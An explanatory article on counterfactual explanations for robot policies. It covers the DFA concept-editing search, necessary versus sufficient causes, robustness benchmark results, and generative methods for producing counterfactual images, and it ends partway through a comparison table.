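# Counterfactual explanations for robot policies: editing visual inputs to find what would change the robot's actions

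## What does it mean to explain a robot's action with a counterfactual?

A counterfactual explanation of a robot's action is a statement that the robot would have acted differently if the scene had differed in one particular respect. Researchers took the idea from earlier work on loan decisions and image recognition and now apply it to robots that learn their behaviour from examples. A neural network controls such a robot, and it contains no written rules to consult after a failure. An investigator can still find out which features of the scene mattered by changing them and watching whether the robot's behaviour changes.

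*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imagined household robot. Its owner asks it to fetch a glass mug, and it crashes into the coffee table. The owner does not know that the factory trained the robot only on ceramic and metal mugs, and cannot tell from the crash alone whether the cause was the glass, the mug's position or the coffee table. If the owner also sees the robot successfully fetch a ceramic mug from the same place, with everything else in the room unchanged, the only difference between the two scenes is the mug's material, which suggests that the glass caused the crash.

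In ordinary manipulation tasks, too, an observer can see a failure without knowing its cause. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

### Policies, rollouts and unfamiliar scenes

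The learned part of the robot is its policy, a function that takes an observation and outputs an action. An observation is the information the robot receives at one moment. It is usually incomplete. For example, a mug behind a cereal box doesn't appear in the camera image. An action is a movement command. In one of the simulated environments that Peng and colleagues use, it consists of four numbers that set the gripper's pose for picking up and placing an object. A policy whose main input is camera images is called a visuomotor policy.

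A rollout is one complete run, in which the policy receives the starting scene, produces an action, receives the resulting scene, and continues until the task ends. Many policies are probabilistic, so the same image can produce different actions on different occasions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard notation, π(a | s), for the probability that the policy selects action a in state s. One run with a glass mug and one with a ceramic mug may differ by chance, so a careful comparison repeats both.

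Most of these policies come from imitation learning, which trains a policy on examples of someone else doing the task. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person operates the robot while a computer records each observation and the action the person took. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising their negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a (*Physical AI*, 2026). That sum contains no information about which part of the image the person relied on. If every mug in the recordings was opaque, a network that relies on opacity fits the data as well as one that relies on shape.

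The difference shows only when the scene changes. The owner's glass mug is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the scenes a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Some changes cause many more failures than others. LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of manipulation skills, varies one aspect of the scene or the robot's input at a time. The policy presented in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 94.1% of runs with a changed background and 86.8% with changed lighting, but in only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. A good overall score therefore gives little indication of which changes will cause failures.

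To ask about such changes one at a time, an investigator needs names for them. A visual concept is a nameable property of the scene, such as an object's colour, shape, material or presence. A concept value is one setting of that property, such as "glass" for the concept "mug material". Peng and colleagues represent a scene as a list of objects with a value for each object's concepts. The list can be long, since their simulated tabletop allows 29 shapes and 81 colours. It is also never complete, and they assume only that it captures some of the concepts that affect behaviour. An investigator who edits only what is on the list therefore cannot identify a cause that is missing from it.

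### The smallest change that alters the output

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a person is refused a loan because their annual income is £30,000, and is told that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanation gives the values the decision was based on and the smallest change to them that would have changed the decision. It does not need to describe the system's internal logic.

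In a review of the field, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the search for such an explanation as the minimisation of

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the system's output for x′, and y′ is the desired output. The first term shrinks as f(x′) approaches y′, the second shrinks as x′ approaches x, and λ sets the balance between them.

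The explanation depends on how the distance d is defined. A difference in pounds works for a loan form, but counting altered pixels is a poor measure for images, because many faint, scattered changes can alter a network's output without a person learning anything from them. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore restrict the permitted edits. They take a second image that the network already assigns to the other class and look for the fewest regions they can copy from it into the first image to change the network's answer. They copy features in the network's internal grid, not pixels. In their example, they ask why a network identifies a bird as a Crested Auklet and not a Red Faced Cormorant. The crown and slender neck may both have contributed to the answer, but the two species largely share these features. Replacing the beak region moves the network's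 output towards the cormorant.

Peng and colleagues adapt this minimum-edit idea to robots, measuring the size of an edit by the number of concepts it changes. Turning a glass mug into a ceramic one counts as a single edit, regardless of how many pixels change. The result is a counterfactual state, which is a version of an observed scene, changed as little as possible, in which the policy acts differently.

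Two cautions from Wachter and colleagues also apply to robots. First, a counterfactual describes how a system's output depends on its input, which may not match how the world works. If a robot fails with a glass mug and an edit to the camera image restores its success, this shows that the policy responds badly to the appearance of glass, not that glass is hard to grip. Swapping the physical mug would also change its weight and friction, so it would not isolate the effect of appearance. Second, the smallest change is not always the most helpful one. A loan applicant gains little from hearing about a fact that nobody can alter, and several different changes may each lead to approval.

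### When the output is a whole run

A robot's action changes what its camera records next, whereas an image classifier just gives one answer. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as basic to how robots operate. The loop complicates the definition of a counterfactual explanation in several ways.

To begin with, there is often no label to flip. A bird is an auklet or a cormorant, but an arm's action is a list of continuous numbers, and almost any edit to the image will shift them slightly. Someone has to decide how large a difference counts. Peng and colleagues settle this with a demonstration from the user. They look for the fewest concept changes after which the policy's action at every time step t lies within a tolerance ε of the user's action at that step:

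|a_t(edited) − a_t(user)| < ε for all t

The condition covers the whole run, so an edit that improves only the opening movement does not qualify.

Small differences can also grow. An early error may take the robot to a state that the human demonstrator rarely visited, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that another error is more likely there. A shift of a few millimetres in the first action might therefore lead to a missed grasp. The robot might also correct the shift and complete the grasp, since it receives new images as it moves. Comparing the policy's actions on an original and an edited image is quick, but only a rollout from the edited scene can show whether the task would have ended differently.

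Gajcin and Dusparic raise a more basic objection, that the reason for an action may not lie in the current scene. An autonomous taxi may take a long route because it is on its way to collect a second passenger, and no change to the view ahead would explain the detour. They list five kinds of cause that a counterfactual might vary (the features of the scene, the goal, the preferred objective, outside events and social expectations) and three kinds of outcome that might change (a single action, a plan or an entire policy). Image edits cover only the first kind of cause. This limit is tolerable for a policy that carries out one short task from camera images, because the image is most of the information it has, but it would leave out much of the explanation for a robot that pursues several goals over an hour.

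### Restoring edits and breaking edits

A restoring edit turns a scene where the policy fails into one where it succeeds, as when the glass mug is changed to ceramic. A breaking edit does the reverse. If the owner had started with a ceramic mug, changing it to glass would have been a breaking edit.

Restoring edits are for investigating a failure that has already happened. They need a standard of success for that scene, which a failing robot cannot supply, so Peng and colleagues ask the user for a demonstration. Breaking edits need only a successful run, so engineers can look for them before anything has gone wrong.

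Recent experiments with physical robots show that ordinary changes can make a policy fail, though the researchers changed the objects on the table rather than the images. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), the robot had to transfer a cucumber in one task and hand over a flower in another. Placing a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot next to the cucumber, reduced the success rate of π0.5, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, from 90% to 35% across the two tasks (from 18 successes in 20 trials to 7). *ReShoot* (2026) reports that colour alone can make a policy fail. The policy succeeded in roughly half its trials with black objects, but in none of 40 trials across four tasks when the objects had colours absent from its training data.

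These success rates cover many trials, but a counterfactual explanation concerns one scene. The carrot did not make every attempt fail, so a person who wants to know why a particular attempt failed still has to test that attempt.

A successful restoring edit also doesn't prove that its concept was the only cause. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that more than one concept may restore the desired behaviour, and they show the user both runs to let them check the inference. Conversely, if the glass confuses the policy and the coffee table also blocks the arm, changing only one may leave the robot crashing, in which case a search limited to single edits would find nothing.

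### Whether a concept should matter

An edit can show that the policy's behaviour depends on a concept, but the user decides whether it should. A concept is task-relevant if it should affect how the user wants the task done, and task-irrelevant if it should not.

In the mug example, if the owner would be happy with any mug, material is irrelevant to the task, and a policy that fetches ceramic mugs but fails on glass ones has a defect. If the owner wants the glass mug, material distinguishes the right object from the others on the shelf, so a policy that stops reaching for the mug once an edit has turned it ceramic is behaving correctly. The same test could therefore give the same result in both households but indicate a defect in only one.

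Peng and colleagues argue that designers cannot settle this beforehand, because users differ and instructions leave things out. An owner who asks for a mug may consider the glass object a cup. A user may say "get the fruit" and mean any fruit, even though the policy was trained to fetch apples. Similarly, an extra object matters when it blocks the way but not when it stands off to one side. Some preferences also cannot be expressed as a yes or no for each concept. For example, a user may accept blue and green objects but not red ones.

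### Other uses of the word

Robotics researchers also use "counterfactual" in other senses, commonly for changing the robot's past actions while leaving the scene as it was. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, start from a failure such as a car crash and search for a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided it. They criticize counterfactual states because advice such as "the car would not have crashed in the left lane" is useless if another vehicle occupied that lane. *WhatIf* (2026) alters actions in robot manipulation to separate failures that a better action would have prevented from those that no action could have prevented. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds only five on counterfactual states and six on counterfactual sequences.

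A method from automated planning is more similar to the restoring edit. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) alters the problem given to a planner. In one example, a delivery task has no solution while the driver is at the coffee shop and the truck is at the depot, and moving the driver to the depot makes it solvable.

A third use changes the instruction and keeps the scene the same. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark LIBERO-CF to give policies new, feasible instructions in scenes familiar from training. The policy π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%.

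## How is the edit that changes the outcome found, one visual concept at a time?

The glass-mug explanation came from comparing two runs that differed only in the mug's material, but someone first has to discover that material is the property to change. Peng and colleagues do this with a procedure called DFA, named for its three phases: diagnosis, feedback and adaptation. The diagnosis phase searches for a restoring edit by trying changes to the listed visual concepts, running the policy in each altered scene, and keeping the smallest change after which the robot acts as the user wanted.

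### From a failed run to a restoring edit

The simplest environment in which Peng and colleagues tested DFA is 2D Navigation. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 36-by-36-pixel image and has 20 time steps to reach a coloured goal in the bottom right corner. It learns from ten demonstrations. Suppose the goal was red in all of them, and the user now presents a yellow goal.

Diagnosis begins with the user watching the agent run in the new scene and judging whether it succeeded. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once by steering the agent from the same starting scene to the yellow goal, and the software records the action at every step.

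An encoder then converts the starting image into a list of concept values. For each concept of each object, the list contains a row of zeros and ones with one position per possible value. With the colours in the order red, green, blue, yellow, the yellow goal's colour becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). An absent object gets only zeros, so the list can also record that the scene has no second object.

The editor changes this list. Replacing (0, 0, 0, 1) with (1, 0, 0, 0) turns the goal red, and replacing an object's row with zeros removes the object. A generative model then produces an image from the edited list and the original image. The original is included because the list omits most of the scene, and those parts should stay the same.

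Finally, the software runs the policy from the edited scene and compares its actions with the user's. If the agent now moves to the bottom right corner as the user did, the change from yellow to red is a candidate explanation. Otherwise, the software tries another edit. Peng and colleagues search exhaustively, but save time by checking whether an object's presence affects behaviour before trying its individual colours and shapes. Testing four colours takes little time, but the number of edits grows quickly as the list of concepts gets longer.

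DFA treats the policy as a black box, so it needs no record of which colours the training data contained. A system with a readable structure can avoid much of the trial and error. *ConceptTree* (2026) describes a decision tree that selects a robot's next skill by testing one concept after another. When the tree selects the wrong skill, the diagnosis looks at the paths that lead to the correct skill, picks the one that follows the path taken for longest, and identifies the first test where the two differ. This method doesn't work on a neural network that maps images directly to movements, because the network has no such path.

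### The objective and its two assumptions

Peng and colleagues write the search as a minimisation. With s₀ for the starting scene where the policy failed and s₀′ for its edited version, it is

minimise over Δφ: Σᵢⱼ 1[Φᵢⱼ(s₀) ≠ Φᵢⱼ(s₀′)]

subject to: |aₜ(edited) − aₜ(user)| < ε for every time step t

where s₀′ = Φ⁻¹(f(Φ(s₀), Δφ), s₀)

Φ is the encoder, and Φᵢⱼ is the value it gives to concept j of object i. Δφ is the proposed change, f is the editor that applies it to the list, and Φ⁻¹ is the generative model that turns the edited list back into an image. 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the concept values that differ between the two scenes. The second line is the matching condition introduced earlier, which requires each of the policy's actions in the edited scene to be within ε of the user's. For actions with several numbers, the difference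 is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers.

Counting values this way affects which explanation is selected. In VIMA, the tabletop environment, each object has a colour and a shape, so removing an object changes two values, while recolouring it changes one. If either edit would restore success, the objective selects the recolouring, although a person might find the removal easier to understand.

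The method assumes that the designers know which kinds of concepts can vary, such as the colours and shapes of objects. They do not need to know which values the user's home will contain, and the list can be incomplete. The method also assumes that they have a working editor that can change any listed value, add or remove an object, and produce the corresponding image.

Peng and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable because simulators can already set common properties such as shape and colour, and text-guided image editing is improving. They acknowledge that a cluttered home could contain far too many objects for such a list. A faulty editor is a serious problem because the policy might react to a flaw in the edited image, and the search would record that reaction as an effect of the concept.

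### Three concepts, eight scenes

An invented example shows what the search can and cannot find. A robot fails to fetch a glass mug from a red table in dim light. The list contains three concepts with two values each: the mug is glass or ceramic, the light is dim or bright, and the table is red or white. (Light is not a property of an object, so DFA's encoder would need an extra entry for it.) There are eight possible scenes, so there are seven possible edits to the one where the robot failed. The results table shows the outcome of each edit under two different rules for when the policy fails.

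| What changes | Edited scene | Policy fails if glass AND dim | Policy fails if glass OR red table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | glass, dim, red | fails | fails |
| Mug | ceramic, dim, red | succeeds | fails |
| Light | glass, bright, red | succeeds | fails |
| Table | glass, dim, white | fails | fails |
| Mug and light | ceramic, bright, red | succeeds | fails |
| Mug and table | ceramic, dim, white | succeeds | succeeds |
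| Light and table | glass, bright, white | succeeds | fails |
| All three | ceramic, bright, white | succeeds | succeeds |

Under the AND rule, either changing the mug or brightening the light restores success, and the two edits score equally on the objective. A search that stops at its first success might report the mug and never test the light. An engineer could then conclude that the policy cannot handle glass, even though it handles glass well in bright light.

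Under the OR rule, changing one concept doesn't fix the failure, because changing the mug leaves the red table and changing the table leaves the glass. An engineer who tried only single edits might rule out both concepts, although together they account for the whole failure. DFA's objective allows edits of any size and would select the pair, but only if the search tries pairs.

Edits that each restore success do not always work together, either. Suppose the policy fails with a glass mug in dim light and with a ceramic mug in bright light, perhaps because the mug's brightness confuses it in both cases. In the first case, changing either the mug or the light would restore success, but changing both would make the policy fail again.

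### Necessary and sufficient causes

The two rules illustrate the distinction between necessary and sufficient explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines both for a simulated car on a track with obstacles. A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the crash scene stops the car from failing in the same way. A sufficient explanation is a set that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. Both sets must be minimal, so no smaller part of either would have the same effect.

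In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the collision, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 still causes it together with 5 and 6. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, yet those two alone on the track do not cause a crash. The obstacles that reproduce a failure can therefore differ from those whose removal prevents it, so finding one set does not identify the other.

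When a single edit fixes the failure, the concept it changed was a necessary cause, meaning the robot would not have failed in that scene without it. Under the AND rule, the glass and the dim light are each necessary, and only the two together are sufficient. Under the OR rule, the glass and the red table are each sufficient, and neither is necessary. DFA starts from the failing scene, so it tests only necessity. To test whether glass is sufficient, an investigator would start from a scene where the policy succeeds, such as a ceramic mug on a white table in bright light, and change only the mug to glass. This breaking edit would cause a failure under the OR rule but not under the AND rule.

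The choice of starting scene matters more for a mug's material than for an obstacle. An engineer can take an obstacle off the track, but a mug is always made of some material, so no starting scene can leave the material out. Changing the mug to glass might be enough to cause failure against one background but not another.

In the driving experiments, causes that work only in combination are common. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, searched exhaustively for the smallest sufficient set of obstacles in each of 32 crashes. The median set contained two obstacles on tracks with 6 and three on tracks with 12 or 15. These causes are obstacles on a road rather than colours in a kitchen, but the results give little reason to expect a learned controller's failures to usually have one cause.

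Philosophers call the OR case over-determination. Elimelech and colleagues illustrate it with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, where either match alone would have started the fire. Neither arsonist passes the simple test that the fire would not have happened without them, but Elimelech and colleagues still count each as an actual cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) counts the pair of throws as the cause in a similar case, where two rocks would each have broken a bottle. This disagreement over labels makes little practical difference, since an engineer must deal with both visual concepts either way.

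Yaacov and colleagues also use the degree of responsibility, which gives partial credit in such cases. It equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the element, or 0 if there is none. Under the AND rule, the mug and the light each score 1 and the table scores 0. Under the OR rule, the light scores 0 and the mug and the table each score ½, even though no single edit would reveal the table's influence.

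### Why there can be several answers

Two concepts can tie, as under the AND rule, and so can two values of one concept. For example, a policy that fails to reach a yellow goal might succeed if the goal were red or green. The objective scores these two edits equally because each changes one value.

When a concept has more than two values, the robot's success with ceramic does not show that glass was the problem, because other materials might fail too. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) makes this distinction precise for classifiers. It calls a value a necessary reason for a decision if replacing it with any other value changes the decision. In its example, a system chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. Changing the activity to skiing changes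 the choice to the mountains, but changing it to climbing leaves the choice as the cinema. Reading is therefore not a necessary reason for the cinema, and in this instance no necessary reason exists.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all existing counterfactual methods return the weaker kind of result, a particular replacement that happens to change the decision. DFA's search also returns this kind of result. If it finds that a blue object restores success in VIMA, that is evidence only about blue, not about the 79 colours that are neither blue nor the original. An engineer needs to try several replacements before blaming the original colour.

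A report of a restoring edit is more useful if it also states what stayed the same. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) argues that a counterfactual explanation should name the variables it assumes nobody will change. Under the OR rule, for example, a white table restores success if the mug stays ceramic but not if it is glass. When several edits work, a person can choose the most practical one. Switching on a lamp is easier than retraining a robot to handle glass, even if the two changes get the same score under the formula.

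### Do scene changes interact in practice?

Studies of robot policies disagree on how often changes to a scene make each other's effects worse, partly because they compare different things. Suppose a policy always succeeds in familiar scenes, but succeeds in only 80% of runs with a new table texture and 60% with a new camera position. If the two changes affected it independently, it would succeed in 48% of runs with both (0.8 × 0.6).

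*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that takes images and a written instruction, with pairs of changes drawn from six kinds, including lighting, camera position and the robot's starting pose. Over 2,000 trials per condition, success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the two changes had independent effects.

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite pattern in most of its simulated tests. For 16 of 21 pairs of changes, the success rate with both changes was within 6% of the rate with the harder change alone, which would be about 60% in the example above. Results on a physical robot were similar. It succeeded in 52.8% of trials with a new table texture, 55.6% when the background was also new, and 50.0% when the new texture was combined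 with new distractor objects.

Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers can study such factors separately. The later results make that hard to accept as a general rule, although the two studies differ in their policies, their tasks and the severity of the changes.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboView-Bias*, varied object colour and camera pose in a simulated grasping task. They found that camera pose strongly changed how much colour affected success, while colour had a weaker influence on the effect of camera pose. A search that tests colour edits from one camera position may therefore miss a colour that causes failures from another.

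### Does matching the demonstration mean success?

Requiring every action to lie within ε of the user's has a clear advantage over looking for any change in behaviour, because an edit can replace one failure with another. Elimelech and colleagues show a car that still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but at a different point on the track. Similarly, a household robot might stop hitting the coffee table once the mug is ceramic, but then drop the mug. Comparison with a successful demonstration should usually rule out such an edit.

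The condition also rejects runs that succeed. If the user steers around the left side of the coffee table and the policy goes around the right, the mug arrives but the actions do not match. Even a delay can cause a rejection. If the user moves the gripper by 2, 2, 2 and 0 centimetres in four steps, and the policy starts one step later and moves it by 0, 2, 2 and 2, the gripper follows the same path. But the actions differ by 2 centimetres at the first and last steps, so the condition rejects the run for any ε below 2 centimetres.

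A larger ε accepts more of these runs, but it also accepts failures. In 2D Navigation, an action is the distance the agent moves, so errors in the same direction add up. If ε allows an error of just under half a pixel per step, then after 20 steps the agent could be almost 10 pixels from where the user's demonstration ended, which is more than a quarter of the image's width.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, give an idea of how well the closeness of two gripper paths predicts success. They ran four policies on simulated tasks that involve putting a bowl on a plate, and compared the gripper's paths whenever two policies started from the same scene. They measured distance with dynamic time warping, which aligns the paths first so that a pause does not count as a difference. The median distance was 1.2 centimetres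 when both policies succeeded and 3.8 centimetres when only one did. The middle 90% of distances ran from 0.8 to 2.1 centimetres in the first group and from 1.7 to 8.2 centimetres in the second, so a distance of 1.9 centimetres could belong to either.

These figures compare the paths of different policies, so they do not give a value for ε. They suggest that a close match is good evidence of success, but not proof. Lin and colleagues also found that successful runs were about as far from recorded demonstrations of the same task as those demonstrations were from each other, so an ε stricter than the normal variation between demonstrations would probably reject many good runs.

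Peng and colleagues note that other distance measures could replace theirs, including ones that compare whole trajectories. Another option is to define success directly. Elimelech and colleagues argue that comparing whole trajectories is too strict, because almost any edit changes them slightly, and that a success-or-failure label is too coarse, because it treats different crashes as the same. They ask the user to group similar runs, for instance by which obstacle the car hit. For a restoring edit, checking whether the mug arrived undamaged may be enough, if someone can specify this in advance or watch the runs.

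A search is more likely to be misled by chance than a single comparison, because each extra edit is another opportunity for a lucky run. Two of the four policies that Lin and colleagues tested choose their actions partly at random. If such a policy succeeds in 10% of runs in a scene regardless of the edit, and an investigator tries 20 edits once each, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to restore success. The selected edit therefore needs to be tested in further runs.

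### Why one edited photograph is not enough

The comparison in DFA requires a complete run, but an edited starting image shows at most what the robot would do in the first few moments. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a run could last 240 actions. Two of the policies carried out one action before taking a new image, π0.5 carried out five, and OpenVLA-OFT carried out eight.

Changing the object itself in a simulator solves this, because every later image then shows the ceramic mug. Peng and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. With a real robot, swapping the physical mug would change more than its appearance, so an investigator would have to edit each camera image during the run before the policy receives it. The edits would have to stay consistent from one image to the next while the gripper moves around the mug and partly hides it.

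An alternative that needs no new run is to edit the images recorded during the user's demonstration and check whether the policy's predicted action at each step matches the user's. But each prediction starts from a point on the user's path, so this check cannot show what an early error would have led to.

### When the cause is not on the list

Peng and colleagues included failures that their search could not explain. In 2D Navigation, they moved the goal from the bottom right corner to the bottom left. The only listed concept there is colour, and the agent cannot learn from a colour change that the goal has moved. The search therefore finds no valid counterfactual, and the correct diagnosis is that none of the listed concepts caused the failure.

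Adding location to the list would not solve the problem, because DFA compares the agent's actions with the user's demonstration. Moving the goal back to the bottom right might well restore the agent's success, but its actions would still not match the path the user demonstrated to the bottom left. The comparison works only for edits that leave the correct movements unchanged. Changes of colour meet this condition, changes of shape meet it only where the robot can grip both shapes in the same way, and most changes of position do not meet it.

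A list of colours, shapes and distractors would miss some of the most harmful changes, including a new camera viewpoint, a new starting pose for the robot arm and a moved target object. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of runs in the original scenes and 92.4% with new backgrounds, but only 59.7% with new camera viewpoints and 37.2% with new starting poses. π0, an earlier version of π0.5, succeeded in 15.8% of runs with new viewpoints and 6.6% with new starting poses. Several policies handled extra objects on the table well but failed much more often when the target object had moved.

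A search that finds no edit is also ambiguous. The cause may be missing from the list, or it may be a pair of concepts when the search tried only single ones. The policy may have succeeded by another route that the comparison rejected, or the editor may have drawn the change badly. Yaacov and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by assuming that the car does not crash on an empty track, so removing enough obstacles is guaranteed to prevent the crash. DFA has no such guarantee, since the robot may still fail after every listed concept has changed.

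A missing concept is harder to notice when the search does find an answer. Suppose someone has knocked the camera out of position, and from its new angle the policy fails on yellow objects but not on red ones. This is another case of the AND rule, since the failure requires both the new angle and a yellow object, but camera position isn't on the list of concepts. The search correctly finds that changing the object to red restores success. The engineer then works on the policy's response to yellow, even though straightening the camera would also have fixed the problem.

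The same limit applies to methods that do not edit images. Ahmed and colleagues explain failures from features inside the policy's network, and the prompt for their written explanations limits them to a fixed list of concepts. If the feature for a listed concept never becomes active, their explanation is that the policy did not represent the concept, with no claim about the actual bowl or gripper. A report of an unsuccessful search for edits should likewise claim only that none of the listed changes tried brought the robot's actions close to the user's.

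## How are the edited images made?

The search for a restoring edit relies on an editor that can turn a glass mug into a ceramic one without changing the rest of the image. Researchers have produced such images by re-rendering the scene in a simulator, training an image generator on the policy's own experience, using a generator that represents a scene as separate objects, or giving a general-purpose image editor a written instruction. With some of these methods, the investigator specifies a change and observes what the policy does. With others, the investigator specifies an action and the method generates an image that should produce it, so a person still has to work out what changed.

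### Re-rendering in a simulator

A simulator stores the scene as a list of objects, each with a shape, a position and a material, and computes the camera images from that list. To make a mug ceramic, an investigator changes only its material entry and renders the images again. The mug's shadow also changes, and every camera shows the same edited mug.

The simulator is hard to build. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that an accurate one for a policy that relies on colour images can take months to build in a new environment. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), someone has to find or create a digital model of every object, soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and rendered images don't look like photographs. A policy trained on photographs may therefore behave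 differently simply because the whole scene looks artificial, so an investigator should compare the edited scene with a rendered version of the original, not with the original photograph.

### Generators trained on the policy's own experience

Early generators of counterfactual images were used to explain agents that play Atari video games. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) developed it further. The investigator picks a game frame and a target action, such as "move right" when the agent actually moved left and fired. The method then generates a similar frame intended to make the agent move right, without needing a list of visual concepts.

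The method needs access to the inside of the agent's network, which it treats as two parts. The first part, A, turns a frame s into a summary of 256 numbers, A(s). The second part, π, turns this summary into a probability for each action. In the 2021 version, the training data are frames recorded while the agent plays for 25 million steps. The agent takes a random action about one time in five to reach more varied situations.

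An encoder E compresses each frame into just 16 numbers, E(s). A generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, and training reduces the reconstruction error

‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖²

Trained on this error alone, G learns to ignore the action probabilities, because E(s) already contains enough information to redraw the frame. Changing the probabilities would then not change the picture. Olson and colleagues therefore remove the information about the action from E(s). They train another network, the discriminator, to predict the action probabilities from E(s), and at the same time train E to make the discriminator's prediction as uncertain as possible. G then has to rely on the action probabilities for the parts of the frame related to the agent's choice.

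A weight, λ, controls how strongly training removes this information. If λ is too low, the edits are almost invisible, and if it is too high, the frames become distorted. The 2021 version sets λ to 50 for most agents.

The generator must now be given a new set of action probabilities that favours the target action. The method obtains these by altering the agent's internal summary until π favours the target. Simply setting the target's probability to 1 can produce unrealistic frames, because the agent seldom outputs such probabilities. However, many combinations of the summary's 256 numbers correspond to no situation the agent would ever meet. A Wasserstein autoencoder, with encoder E_w and decoder D_w, reduces this problem by mapping the summaries into a more compact space of 128 numbers, where similar summaries stay close together and fewer points are meaningless.

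The search takes place in this compact space. For a target action a′, it is

minimise over z: ‖z − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z), a′))

The first term keeps z close to the original summary, and the second falls as the target action becomes more probable. For example, raising that probability from 10% to 90% lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the change reduces the total if it adds less than 2.2 to the squared distance. Gradient descent minimizes the total by repeatedly adjusting z in the direction that lowers it. D_w and π convert the resulting z into action probabilities, and G generates the new frame from these probabilities and the original E(s).

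This is the same trade-off as in the formula for loan decisions, except that distance is measured between the agent's internal states, so a small internal change can produce a large or complicated change in the image.

Some of the generated frames are easy to interpret. In one from the submarine game Seaquest, a new enemy on the left makes the agent turn around and fire. Another Seaquest frame contains two submarines, which never happens in the training data. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappear. In a test with 30 people, the generated frames scored 4.00 for realism on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.97 for real frames.

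Olson and colleagues also tried a simpler method that always returns a real frame. It searches the 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent took another action, and picks the one whose internal summary is closest to the original's. Even the best match could differ from the original in many ways, for instance because the game had restarted. A robot would have far fewer images to choose from, since a camera recording ten images per second would take 29 days to collect 25 million.

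### Treating each action as a kind of image

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) criticize this design because training never requires the finished frame to make the agent take the target action. Training only teaches G to redraw each frame using the agent's action probabilities for that frame, so the method relies on the assumption that changing those probabilities will produce a suitable new frame.

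Their alternative borrows from image translation, in which a network learns to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras while keeping the background. They sort the recorded frames by the action the agent took, so that all the "left" frames form one group and all the "right" frames another. A generator based on StarGAN, a network designed to translate between several groups of images, then learns to move a frame from one group to another. Its training minimises

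L_adv + λ_cls L_cls + λ_rec L_rec

The adversarial loss, L_adv, penalises frames that a discriminator can distinguish from real ones. The classification loss is

L_cls = −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′))

where D_cls is a part of the discriminator that has learned to predict the agent's action from a frame. This loss is small when D_cls assigns the generated frame to the target action. The reconstruction loss is

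L_rec = ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

A cycle-consistency loss measures how much a frame differs from the original after the generator translates it to the target action a′ and then back to the original action a. A generator that changed the background unnecessarily would have difficulty restoring it in the second translation.

The agent only labels the frames, so the method works without access to its network. Huber and colleagues leave out random actions, remove duplicate frames and balance the number of frames per action. For one Pacman agent, skipping these steps reduced the action-change rate from 59% to 45%.

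The comparison between GANterfactual-RL and the method of Olson and colleagues used three Pacman agents with different reward functions and two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see its own ship. Proximity is 1 minus the average change in a colour value, as a fraction of the largest possible change. Sparsity is the share of colour values that stay the same. Each table cell gives the result for GANterfactual-RL first, then the result for Olson and colleagues' method.

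| Agent | Action-change rate | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, default rewards | 59% / 28% | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.73 / 0.33 | 0.011 / 0.085 |
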